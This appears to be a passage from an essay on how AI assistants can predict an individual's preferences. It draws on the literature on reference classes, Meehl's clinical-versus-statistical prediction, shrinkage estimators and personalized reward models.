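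The 17% comes from a search for the worst case, and models that developers would actually build may agree more often. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that, even if many good models for predicting reoffending exist, what matters is how much their predictions overlap, and the problem may be far less severe than the worst case suggests. Still, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes from 1,500 models trained on medical images, such as X-rays and breast ultrasounds, that relying on any single model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adds that the disagreement can fall disproportionately on marginalized people.

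Developers often respond by averaging several models. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, offer a procedure that uses the disagreement to improve the models:

1. Find everyone for whom the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen margin.
2. Divide these people by which model gives the higher probability, which leaves at least one large group.
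3. Compare each model's average prediction for a large group with what actually happened in it. The two averages differ, so at least one model must be wrong.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the group by the size of its error, and start again.

Suppose one model predicts a 70% chance that each of 500 people wants full disclosure, the other predicts 40%, and 45% of them actually want it. Lowering the first model's predictions for these people by 25 points reduces its average squared error among them by 0.25², or about 0.06. Since the error cannot fall below zero, these corrections must eventually end, leaving two models that rarely disagree. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, two fairly accurate models need about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 data points to agree within 5 points for about 95% of people.

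The procedure guarantees agreement but not accuracy, so both models might predict 40% for Ruth and be equally wrong. Roth and colleagues also discuss Kasey, a man about whom the models still disagree when the process stops. The procedure can't determine his true probability, but it does guarantee that few people are in his position, so an institution could give him a panel of experts or the more favourable prediction.

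That promise holds only if the data represent the people the system will serve. Paid annotators supply much of the comparison data for AI assistants, so two reward models could agree for 99% of annotators and still disagree for many users.

### Reference classes inside learned models

Developers who train reward models seldom state a reference class, but their choice of inputs determines one. Two users with identical inputs get identical predictions, however much they differ in other ways. Roth and Tolbert describe training as an automatic search for groupings of similar cases.

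| Design | People the user is compared with | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | Everyone who judged answers | Everything particular to the user |
| Demographic description in the model's input | People of the same age, sex or country | Differences within the group |
| Matching to similar users | People who made similar choices before | Tastes that those choices did not reveal |
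| A few shared dimensions of taste | People at the same point on those dimensions | Tastes outside the dimensions |

In the last design, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, developers first learn a small number of scoring functions from many people. For each new user they then fit only a set of weights:

u(a, Ruth) = w₁R₁(a) + w₂R₂(a) + … + w_K R_K(a)

Here R₁ to R_K are the shared scores for answer a, and w₁ to w_K are Ruth's weights. A few comparisons are enough to estimate the weights because K is small. But if the shared scores reflect only length and warmth, no set of weights can represent a preference for hearing bad news slowly. The model would predict Ruth's choices from those of people who like the same length and warmth, regardless of how they want to hear a prognosis.

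Choosing a comparison group by demographics can also insult people. Roth and Tolbert describe an evening at the Black historian John Hope Franklin's club in Washington, when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so race was some evidence of who was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, which made his race irrelevant. An assistant that infers Ruth's wishes from her age makes the same mistake if she has already said what she wants.

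Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape the problem, because they can use a very large number of facts about each case, which amounts to using a narrow class, and still predict new cases reliably. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often disagree about individuals. Both claims can be true, because a network can be accurate on average even when the data support more than one prediction for a given case. For Ruth, the disagreement matters more than the average accuracy. Buchholz's argument also requires detailed data about each person, which an assistant does not have for a new user.

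### Comparing a person with themselves

A reference class can consist of one person's own actions on other occasions. Buchholz describes the American trial of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught with 427.7 grams of heroin after at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The first estimate multiplied the amount from that one trip by eight, and the judgment based on it was overturned for lack of specific evidence. A later estimate for the earlier trips used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport.

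Dawid gives a cleaner version, in which Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his failure rate in his other exams, which ignores how hard the statistics exam is, or other students' failure rate in statistics, which ignores how able Karl is. A third possibility is Karl's failure rate over many attempts at this exam. If he could take it often enough, information about other students or other exams would not change that figure.

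Predictions about preferences have the same three sources: Ruth's answers to other questions, other people's answers to this question, and Ruth's own answers to this question. The last source distinguishes preferences from most outcomes in the literature on risk. Sam's insurer cannot average repeated observations of his death, but an assistant can often ask Ruth what she wants and ask again later.

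Her answers make the choice of class less important. Suppose people asked about disclosure give their settled answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. On that assumption they would repeat themselves 68% of the time, the same rate as the ten people who repeated their choices between AI answers after three days. If Ruth says yes, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that she really wants full disclosure:

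| Starting class | Before asking | After one yes | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses over 60 | 40% | 73% | 91% |
| Everyone | 70% | 90% | 97% |

The two classes start 30 points apart and end about 6 apart. The calculation assumes that the errors in Ruth's two answers are independent, but if she took "full disclosure" to mean telling her family, she would probably make the same mistake both times.

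Asking can also change the answer. Dawid supposes that each failure makes Karl less confident and so more likely to fail again. Karl's long-run failure rate then depends partly on chance results in his first few attempts, so it is a poor measure of his risk on his first attempt. Likewise, Ruth may have no settled view until somebody asks her, and how they ask may influence the view she forms.

An assistant also cannot ask her about every choice it makes in writing to her, such as which treatment to mention first or how much to say about pain. For those choices, it has to rely on what she has said about other things and on what other people in her situation wanted.

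## Statistical rules against personal judgement

Suppose an assistant has a few facts about Ruth and survey answers from people like her, and must use them to predict what she wants. A formula could make the prediction, or someone could read the facts and form an impression. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1920s, mostly on outcomes such as reoffending and recovery from illness, and formulas have usually done at least as well as personal judgement.

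### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl defined this debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in which he asked whether statistical rules or clinical judgement predicted people's behaviour more accurately. A statistical rule uses a fixed procedure, based on past frequencies, to turn recorded facts into a prediction. In clinical judgement, a person weighs the case informally.

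Recht describes how Meehl limited the question. The outcome had to be one of a few possibilities, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The statistical rule and the clinician had to work from the same facts about each case. They were judged by their average performance over many cases, so a correct prediction about an unusual person counted no more than one about a typical person. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

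A statistical rule can be built from human judgements instead of test scores. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its 30 items were psychiatrists' judgements, including whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reproduces the results by type of outcome, which together imply that the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff's overall prognosis for about 45%. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, since the staff also decided, at a meeting, how well each patient had recovered.

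### A century of comparisons

The earliest known comparison is from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and gave one point for each fact that favoured success. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess then compared predictions from his count with those of prison psychiatrists. Recht gives these figures:

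| Source of the prediction | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count, with ten points as the cut-off | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the count gave a prediction for everybody. Grove and Meehl describe the same study as having 3,000 parolees, where Recht reports 1,000. In their account, three psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, a count that gave a steady job the same weight as a criminal record roughly matched trained psychiatrists on one kind of prediction and beat at least some of them on the other.

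In later studies, experts did not beat statistical rules even when they had more information. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their high-school record. The counsellors had the same two measures, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

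*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a similar result from Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated prisoners before the parole board decided 743 cases. A year later, the ratings had almost no relation to how the parolees had behaved, with a correlation of 0.06 at best. Three facts from the prisoners' records had a correlation of 0.22, which is also weak and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

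The largest review is by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They collected 136 studies of health and behaviour, which contained 617 separate comparisons, and found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report the count by study. They called a result a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy:

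| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formal method clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinical judgement clearly better | 8 |

In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did they have less. Their experience and training made little difference to how they compared with the formula. Grove had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. A second review, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions. According to Recht, statistical methods did better in 52% of them, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two performed similarly in 38%.

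Some of this evidence is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of research on predicting crime and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used substitutes, such as legal decisions, for experts' judgements. A later meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only direct comparisons between formal tools and unstructured judgements. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, the tools still predicted offending better.

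Acting on a prediction can also distort the comparison. If hospital staff take precautions with patients they expect to be violent, and the precautions work, their correct predictions will look like mistakes. Dawes and colleagues accept that such an explanation might fit a single study. But critics need a different explanation for each study, and Dawes and colleagues object that the critics offer no data for any of them.

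### Does averaging settle the contest?

Recht thinks the contest was rigged from the start, because anyone who scores predictions by their average has already chosen the statistical method. To show this, he lets x stand for the recorded facts about a person, y for the outcome (1 if it happens and 0 if not) and p for the prediction. A scoring function S(p, y) rates each prediction, and a method's result over N people is

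average score = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

People with the same recorded facts must get the same prediction, so Recht collects them into groups. If n(x) people have facts x, and the outcome happens to a share q(x) of them, the average becomes

average score = Σ (n(x)/N) × [q(x) S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) S(p(x), 0)], summed over every x

The individuals have dropped out of the formula. All that matters about a group is its size and its rate, and the best prediction for each group depends on the rate alone. A common choice for S is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. The part in square brackets is then

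q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same for every prediction, and the term before it is smallest when p = q, so the best prediction is the group's own rate. For the 50 nurses over 60, of whom 40% wanted full disclosure, predicting 40% gives an average error of 0.24, while predicting 70% gives 0.33.

Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best method. The algebra is correct, but it does not explain the experimental results. It identifies the best prediction for somebody who knows only x, and most of the clinicians knew more. Suppose a clinician notices something the survey did not record, and it divides the nurses into two equal groups with rates of 30% and 50%. By the same algebra, the clinician should predict 30% for one group and 50% for the other, which lowers the average error from 0.24 to 0.23. A useful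 cue improves an averaged score, so experts with better information could have won Meehl's contest under his own scoring. The proof also concerns the best possible rule, with rates known in hindsight, so it does not explain why Burgess's unweighted count, which was not such a rule, still performed competitively.

The experts must therefore have lost because of how they used what they knew. Dawes and colleagues review research that divides expert judgements into three parts: a weighted sum of the facts, which a simple formula can reproduce; a consistent remainder, which presumably contains the expert's intuition about how the facts fit together; and random inconsistency. Only the weighted sum had any relation to what happened. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, pathologists rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings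 had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined their nine ratings predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists had seen the relevant features but combined them badly.

Inconsistency alone can outweigh the benefit of a good cue. The clinician who divides the nurses into two groups has an average error 0.01 lower than someone who says 40% for every nurse. But if the clinician's probabilities vary at random around the right values, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average error rises by 0.2², or 0.04, and the clinician does worse than the person who always says 40%.

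Experts sometimes predict better than a statistical rule when they have information that the rule lacks. Dawes and colleagues cite a study of critically ill patients in which a specialist who had examined them predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. A later version of the system then predicted survival better than doctors did. This suggests that the specialist's advantage may have come from information collected at the bedside, which a better formula could also use.

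### When should someone override the rule?

A defender of clinical judgement can reply that experts notice exceptions. Meehl himself supplied the standard example, in which a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone who then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast should stop believing the 84%.

Grove and Meehl argue that most exceptions are less clear than this one. Anybody can see the cast, and everybody knows that it keeps people at home. But a parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed may have misread the prisoner, and seeming to have changed may have little to do with reoffending.

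Simple arithmetic shows how good a person has to be at finding exceptions. Suppose a rule makes yes-or-no predictions and is right for 70 of 100 people. A helper who knows these people reverses the prediction for 20 of them. Each reversal gains a correct prediction if the rule was wrong about that person and loses one if the rule was right:

| True exceptions among the 20 | Correct predictions gained | Correct predictions lost | People predicted correctly |
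|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 74 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 66 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 62 |

The last row shows what the helper could expect from choosing 20 people at random, since the rule is wrong about 30% of people. The helper improves on the rule only if more than half of the 20 are true exceptions. A helper who finds eight is better than chance at spotting the rule's mistakes, but overriding the rule for all 20 people still adds more errors than it corrects.

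More accurate rules are harder to improve in this way. If a rule is 70% likely to be right about someone, a new fact justifies reversing its prediction only if the fact is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as common among people the rule gets wrong as among people it gets right. If the rule is 90% likely to be right, the fact must be more than nine times as common. The professor's hip cast easily exceeds that threshold, because almost nobody who goes to the cinema is wearing one.

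The threshold also depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose a rule predicts that a patient does not want to hear survival odds. If telling someone who does not want to know is three times as harmful as withholding the odds from someone who does, the helper should reverse the prediction only when at least 75% sure that it is wrong.

Grove and Meehl use the same arithmetic to argue that clinicians' overrides have mostly been mistakes. A clinician and a formula are equally accurate in the cases where they agree. If clinicians were usually right in the other cases, they would be more accurate than formulas overall, and the studies show that they are not.

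But Grove and Meehl also see a weakness in this argument. Many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, not because the case is an exception. Suppose a clinician departs from the 70% rule in 30 of 100 cases. Five are deliberate exceptions, and the clinician is right in four of them, which adds three correct predictions. The other 25 come from careless weighing, and the clinician is right in only ten, which loses five. The clinician ends with 68 correct predictions, two fewer than the rule. A hospital that banned only the deliberate exceptions would lower the figure to 65. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggest that clinicians should generally follow the formula and override it only in very clear cases.

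People find this advice hard to follow. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of several baseball players had won an annual award. They told the participants, correctly, that a simple rule based on team standings picked the winner 70% of the time. On average, participants scored lower than they would have by applying the rule every time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues warn that researchers have run such tests in only a few settings.

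Someone can also mistake an ordinary strength for an exception if they have not checked how many other people share it. Dawes once screened applicants to a graduate psychology programme by grades and test scores, and told the other members of the admissions committee that they would see only those who passed. He secretly added some rejected applicants who had a strength that the scores did not reflect. The committee rated none of them high enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was another applicant with a comparable strength and better scores.

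Some evidence supports combining statistical rules with personal judgement. In a 1990 study of business forecasts, Blattberg and Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager". Their managers had information that the models did not, so the result does not show that people combine the same facts better than a formula. But it suggests that a helper's opinion can be worth including with a fixed weight, even when the helper should not have a veto.

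### Predicting what somebody will like

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found that a recommender system, a program that predicts ratings from other people's ratings, predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did. They chose jokes because taste looks like a much better subject for personal judgement than parole. A spouse has years of evidence about what makes someone laugh, while most parole interviewers have met the prisoner once.

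Cass Sunstein described one of the studies in Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of people, mostly friends or relatives, who had come to a Chicago museum together. Everyone rated 12 jokes. Each participant then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender also started from four ratings, and used data from 454 people to learn how ratings of some jokes relate to ratings of others. The participants predicted fairly well, but the recommender was more accurate. *It's No Joke* describes another comparison, which used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends.

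Partners had more information about each other than the program did, so this resembles the studies in which clinicians had extra facts and still predicted less accurately than the statistical rules. But the program had the advantage of ratings from hundreds of other people, so it could work out which jokes most people find funny without using any information about the partner.

Suppose a pun has an average rating of 30 out of 100, and one man gives it 38 because he likes puns more than most people do. A program that predicts the average for everybody is off by 8 points. His wife knows that he likes puns, but she overestimates how popular they are and predicts 55, so she is off by 17. The program's prediction is more accurate, even though only his wife knew how his taste differs from other people's. A fairer test of knowledge about a partner would give both the program and the spouse the average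 rating of each joke and score only individual fidelity, which is how well they predict the partner's departures from that average.

Partners seem to rely partly on what people in general like. *Preference Prediction in Couples* asked 2,854 people in a representative German survey to predict which common foods their partner liked. Their predictions were more accurate for stereotypical preferences than for idiosyncratic ones, for likes than for dislikes, and for strong preferences than for moderate ones.

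People have sometimes done better than programs. In *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, an early study of book and film recommendations, friends made better suggestions than six online systems. The systems were primitive by current standards, and the task was more open than predicting a rating, because friends could suggest anything they knew, including items suited to interests the systems had no data on.

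*Who predicts better* (Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues, 2008) compared people with an online recommender. According to *Recommendation as Generalization*, the study found that even strangers could outperform the system for users with atypical profiles. A recommender learns from people whose ratings resemble the user's, and few people's ratings resemble those of an unusual user. A stranger who reads the same profile may guess the reason behind an odd combination of ratings.

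All these studies predate current language models, so they provide little evidence of how well today's systems would predict compared with a spouse. People may also reject a more accurate prediction. Yeomans and colleagues found participants were reluctant to rely on the recommender even though it performed better.

### Do a person's values meet Meehl's conditions?

Predicting which of two answers someone will choose meets Meehl's conditions well. There are two possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and developers measure success by the average over many choices. A reward model is a statistical rule, and everything in the comparative studies favours using one for this task.

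What Ruth values in her care is a different kind of question. Nobody can write a short list of possible answers in advance. Nobody observes what she would endorse on reflection either, so there is no recorded outcome to use as y. Without an outcome, we can't calculate a Brier score or tell whether the rule beat the judge.

A developer can turn part of the question into a closed one by asking whether Ruth would choose answer A or answer B. A rule is then useful, but only for choosing between those answers. If neither lets her ask about pain before hearing the odds, the developer cannot learn from the rule that she would have liked to. Recht makes a related complaint that institutions simplify people's lives into data to make decisions about them. He also warns that rules lose accuracy as the population changes. Dawes and colleagues argue, however, that a rule is easy to update when new results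 come in, while clinicians seldom find out systematically how their predictions turned out. Updating a rule also depends on having outcomes to check.

Some of what matters about Ruth is in free text, such as her messages to the assistant. In 1954 only a person could read such text, but now a language model can too. The model can count as a rule or a judge, depending on how people use it. Grove and Meehl call a procedure mechanical if it follows fixed steps, and actuarial if those steps also come from recorded frequencies. A model trained on what thousands of patients wrote and what they then chose is therefore actuarial, even though its input is text.

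A general chatbot that guesses what Ruth wants from her messages is harder to classify as a statistical rule or as personal judgement. Recht treats AI as the current name for statistical prediction, and a chatbot's training is statistical. But that training did not count how often people who write as Ruth does turn out to want a full prognosis. The chatbot's guess may also change if someone rewords the request or runs it again, and inconsistency was one of the things that made clinicians less accurate. Its fluency is no more evidence of accuracy than the clinicians' training was. Until somebody compares its guesses with what people actually chose, it is more like a widely read clinician who has never kept a record of successes and failures than like a statistical rule.

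A developer could instead divide the work between the language model and a statistical rule. The model would read the messages and record particular facts, such as whether Ruth has asked for numbers or changed the subject when survival came up. The rule would then combine those facts, using weights based on what other patients chose. Dawes and colleagues recommended the same arrangement for human experts, whose impressions can go into a formula as variables so that the results show how useful each one is. Turning text into variables loses some of its meaning. Grove and Meehl grant this, but in their studies the lost meaning generally had not improved the predictions.

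### Unusual people in an average

For closed questions with good records of past outcomes, the evidence favours statistical rules on average. But a method can be more accurate on average and still be wrong about the people who differ most from their group. Suppose 20 of 50 patients who are nurses over 60 want full disclosure, and a rule must predict yes or no for each patient from job and age alone. Its best policy is to predict no for all 50, which is right for 30 and wrong for the 20 who want disclosure. If a friend of each nurse also makes a prediction, the friends might be right about 14 of those 20 but only 14 of the other 30. The rule is then more accurate overall, with 30 correct predictions to the friends' 28, but the friends are more accurate about the nurses who want full disclosure.

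Most comparisons between rules and experts report only the overall score, which cannot show whether something like this happened. The few studies of unusual tastes do not answer the question either. If Ruth is one of the 20, a rule's better overall score is no reason to think it will be right about her.

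## Borrowing information from other people

An assistant can take a weighted average of Ruth's own answers and other people's. Statisticians call this shrinkage. When the data on one person are few or noisy, they move the estimate for that person toward the population mean. Shrinkage is more accurate on average than using either source alone, but its largest errors are about unusual people.

### The shrinkage formula

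For a single question, the estimate of a person's stable position is

estimate = w × (person's own mean) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of times the person has answered, σ² is the variance of those answers around the person's stable position, and τ² is the variance of stable positions across the population. Averaging the n answers reduces the variance from noise to σ²/n. The weight w is close to 1 when people's stable positions differ a lot or the person has answered many times, and close to 0 when the answers are few and noisy.

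Suppose the population mean is 0, τ² is 1, σ² is 4, and each person has answered four times. Then σ²/n is 1 and w is 0.5, so somebody whose answers average 3 gets an estimate of 1.5. For a person whose stable position is θ, the expected squared error is

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × θ² = 0.25 + 0.25θ²

The term with σ² is the variance, which is the error from noise in the person's answers. The term with θ² is the squared bias, which is the error from moving the person's estimate toward people they differ from.

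Using only a person's own mean gives an expected error of 1 for everybody. Shrinkage halves the average error to 0.5, because θ² averages 1 across the population. The expected error is 0.25 for someone exactly at the population mean and 2.5 for someone three standard deviations away. The two methods have equal expected error at √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations. In a normal population, about 8% of people are further from the mean than that, and shrinkage gives them a larger expected error than their own data alone would. Their estimates are also biased toward the population mean. Estimates for the person at 3 average 1.5, so a system that relied on them would keep treating that person as more typical than they are.

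The assistant can't exempt unusual people from shrinkage, because it can't identify them. Among people whose four answers average 3, the average stable position is 1.5, and fewer than 2% have a stable position of 3 or more. Most of the others happened to give high answers.

More answers from each person reduce the problem:

| Answers per person | w | Error using own mean only | Average error with shrinkage | Error with shrinkage at three standard deviations |
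|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Going from 4 answers to 36 lowers the average error by 0.4 and the unusual person's error by more than 2.3. But the share of people who would do better with their own mean alone rises from 8% to about 15%. By then they lose very little, since even the person at three standard deviations has an error of 0.18, compared with 0.11 from their own mean alone.

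The same formula can combine reference classes of different sizes. Of the 50 nurses over 60 in Ruth's survey, 40% wanted full disclosure, compared with 62% of all women over 60. The standard error for the nurses' rate is 7 points. If the true rates for different occupations vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, w is 100/(100 + 49), or about 0.67, and the estimate for nurses is 47%. The rate among the three nurses who had also nursed a dying parent has a standard error of 27 points. Under the same assumption about how much such subgroups vary, it gets a weight of only 0.12 and moves the estimate to about 50%. This estimate summarizes the survey better than any single row does, but because it is so close to 50%, it gives the assistant no reason to prefer either answer for Ruth.

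### The James–Stein result

In practice nobody knows τ², but it is possible to estimate it from the data. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula that does this. Suppose each of N people has an observed mean zᵢ with a noise variance of 1, and the estimates shrink toward 0. Then

estimateᵢ = (1 − (N − 2)/S) × zᵢ, where S = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_N²

Noise makes the observed means more spread out than the stable positions. If the stable positions have variance τ², the observed means have variance τ² + 1, so a large S is a sign that people really differ. The fraction (N − 2)/S estimates 1/(τ² + 1), the weight on the population mean.

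James and Stein proved that with three or more people, this formula has a lower expected total squared error than using each person's own mean. The expected total is N for the own means and N − E[(N − 2)²/S] for the shrunk means, where E is the expected value. The subtracted term is positive whatever the stable positions are, so people don't need to resemble each other, and their stable positions don't need to follow a normal distribution.

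But the guarantee covers only the total error. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a simulation of ten values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage lowered the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates of all nine lower values but raised the error for the value at 4 from 1.08 to 2.04. According to the chapter, statisticians are often reluctant to use shrinkage because they want to protect individuals from "the tyranny of the majority".

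Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the formula on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict how often he would get a hit in the rest of it. The formula put a weight of only 0.21 on a player's own record. It cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18.

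Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from earlier seasons to be an exceptional hitter. He began with an average of .400 and then hit .346. Shrinkage predicted .290, about as far below the true figure as his early average was above it. The formula did not use his earlier seasons, which were the kind of extra data about an unusual person that would have improved the prediction.

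### A cap on shrinkage

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise between shrinkage and relying on a person's own data. In a 1972 sequel, they showed how to limit the risk to each individual while giving up little total accuracy. Their limited-translation estimators shrink as usual but never move an estimate more than a fixed distance from the person's own mean.

In the worked example with four answers each, suppose the cap is 1, which is the standard error of a person's own mean. Somebody whose answers average 3 would normally move to 1.5, but now moves only to 2. The expected errors are:

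| Stable position | Own mean only | Shrinkage | Shrinkage with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.50 | 2.00 |
| Average over the population | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The cap keeps about 94% of the average gain and limits each person's expected error to at most 2, however unusual the person is. Without the cap, that error has no upper limit.

Efron and Morris found a similar trade-off in the baseball data. On a scale where relying on a player's own record has an expected error of 1, ordinary shrinkage could produce an error as high as 4.60 for a single player. Limiting how far shrinkage could move an estimate from the player's own record to about 0.68 standard errors lowered this maximum to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected reduction in error. It also changed the prediction for Clemente to .351, close to his actual .346.

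The cap made the prediction for another player, Thurman Munson, worse. He started the season at .178 and then hit .316. Shrinkage alone would have raised his prediction to .244, but the cap held it to .218. The cap makes predictions better for people who really are unusual and worse for people whose first few answers were unusual by chance. Whether to use it depends on how much worse one large error is than many small ones.

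### Users whose tastes match nobody's

In the examples so far, an unusual person is far from most people on a single scale. A person can also be unusual by agreeing with one group on some things and a different group on others. Researchers who study recommender systems call such people grey sheep users.

Gras, Brun and Boyer, in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep* (2017), measured how accurately a standard system predicts the ratings of people with unusual tastes. They used about 20 million film ratings, on a scale from half a star to five stars, and labelled the 6% of users with the most atypical ratings as grey sheep. The system described each user and each film by 20 numbers. It learned these from everyone's ratings, with a penalty on large numbers, which is a form of shrinkage. The median error was 0.78 stars for ordinary users and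 1.18 for grey sheep, which is 51% higher. Three quarters of ordinary users had errors below 0.95, while three quarters of grey sheep had errors above 1.01.

The grey sheep had rated 103 films on average, so they were not new users with little data. But part of the gap may be noise, because people who rate carelessly also produce atypical ratings, and no system can predict those well. Gras and colleagues did not ask users to rate the same films again, so they could not separate unusual tastes from inconsistent ratings.

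They tried three remedies. Training a model only on grey sheep made its predictions for them about 8% worse. Giving grey sheep more weight in the shared model brought no real improvement. Grey sheep may have little in common with each other, which would explain both results. Two people can both be unlike the majority and still disagree about every film. Training only on grey sheep also leaves out ordinary users' ratings, which help the system learn which films are alike.

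The third remedy worked better. Gras and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 300 grey sheep, using that person's ratings and those of the ordinary users who agreed with them most. With 100 such users, the median error was 1.21, slightly worse than the standard model's 1.17 for these people. With 1,500, it fell to 1.06, and 72% of the 300 got better predictions than from the standard model. A person with no close match may therefore need partial matches with many people. For those who gained little, the researchers tried up to 500 random sets of ordinary users and often found one that helped. This result is weaker because each person had only about 20 test ratings, so some sets would do well by luck.

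A system has to identify grey sheep before it can treat them differently. *Using Outlier Detection to Identify Grey-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems* (Zheng, 2025) compared 12 methods for identifying them and found that the methods caught more grey sheep when they used learned descriptions of taste, like the 20 numbers above.

### Bias and variance in reward models

Training a reward model involves the same trade-off between bias and variance as the shrinkage formula. A pooled reward model has low variance because it is trained on a lot of data, but it is biased for anyone whose preferences differ from the group's. A model trained on one person's comparisons avoids that bias but has high variance.

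Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed the options between one model for everyone and one model per person, in which developers sort users into K groups and train a model for each. They proved an upper limit on the loss. One part of this limit grows roughly in proportion to K/n, where n is the number of comparisons per person, because more groups mean more to learn from the same data. Another part depends on how much people differ from the rest of their group, and falls as the groups become narrower. The theorem does not give the best K for a real population, because it contains unknown constants and nobody knows in advance how people differ.

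In practice, either side of the trade-off can matter more. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to choose among several drafts written for a particular user. For product reviews, a model trained only on that user's data chose worse drafts than a model trained on all users' data. On another task, the model trained on all users' data did no better than chance.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the shrinkage formula to reward models, using data from 1,394 people who had rated AI answers from 0 to 100. Raj fitted a line for each person that converted the reward model's score into that person's rating, then shrank the line's slope and starting level toward the population's. The typical error on new ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with each person's own line and 23.3 with shrinkage. Shrinkage was more accurate than the person's own line for 77% of people.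 The share for whom it wasn't, 23%, is well above the 8% in the worked example, though chance variation in a small number of test ratings would explain some of the difference.

With about three ratings from a person, shrinkage did worse than the population line, probably because three points are too few to show how noisy a person's ratings are. Shrinkage began to do better than the population line at five ratings, while a person's own line needed about 20 to match it. Demographics could not replace individual data. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender was clearly related to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their starting levels.

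But the improvement does not help an assistant choose an answer. Adjusting only the starting levels reduced error by 7.5%, most of the total 8.6% reduction. These levels are much like Ana's tendency to give high ratings, which doesn't affect comparisons. Changing the slope doesn't reorder the answers either, as long as the slope stays positive. With and without shrinkage, the model picked the answer people preferred in the same 68.3% of pairs.

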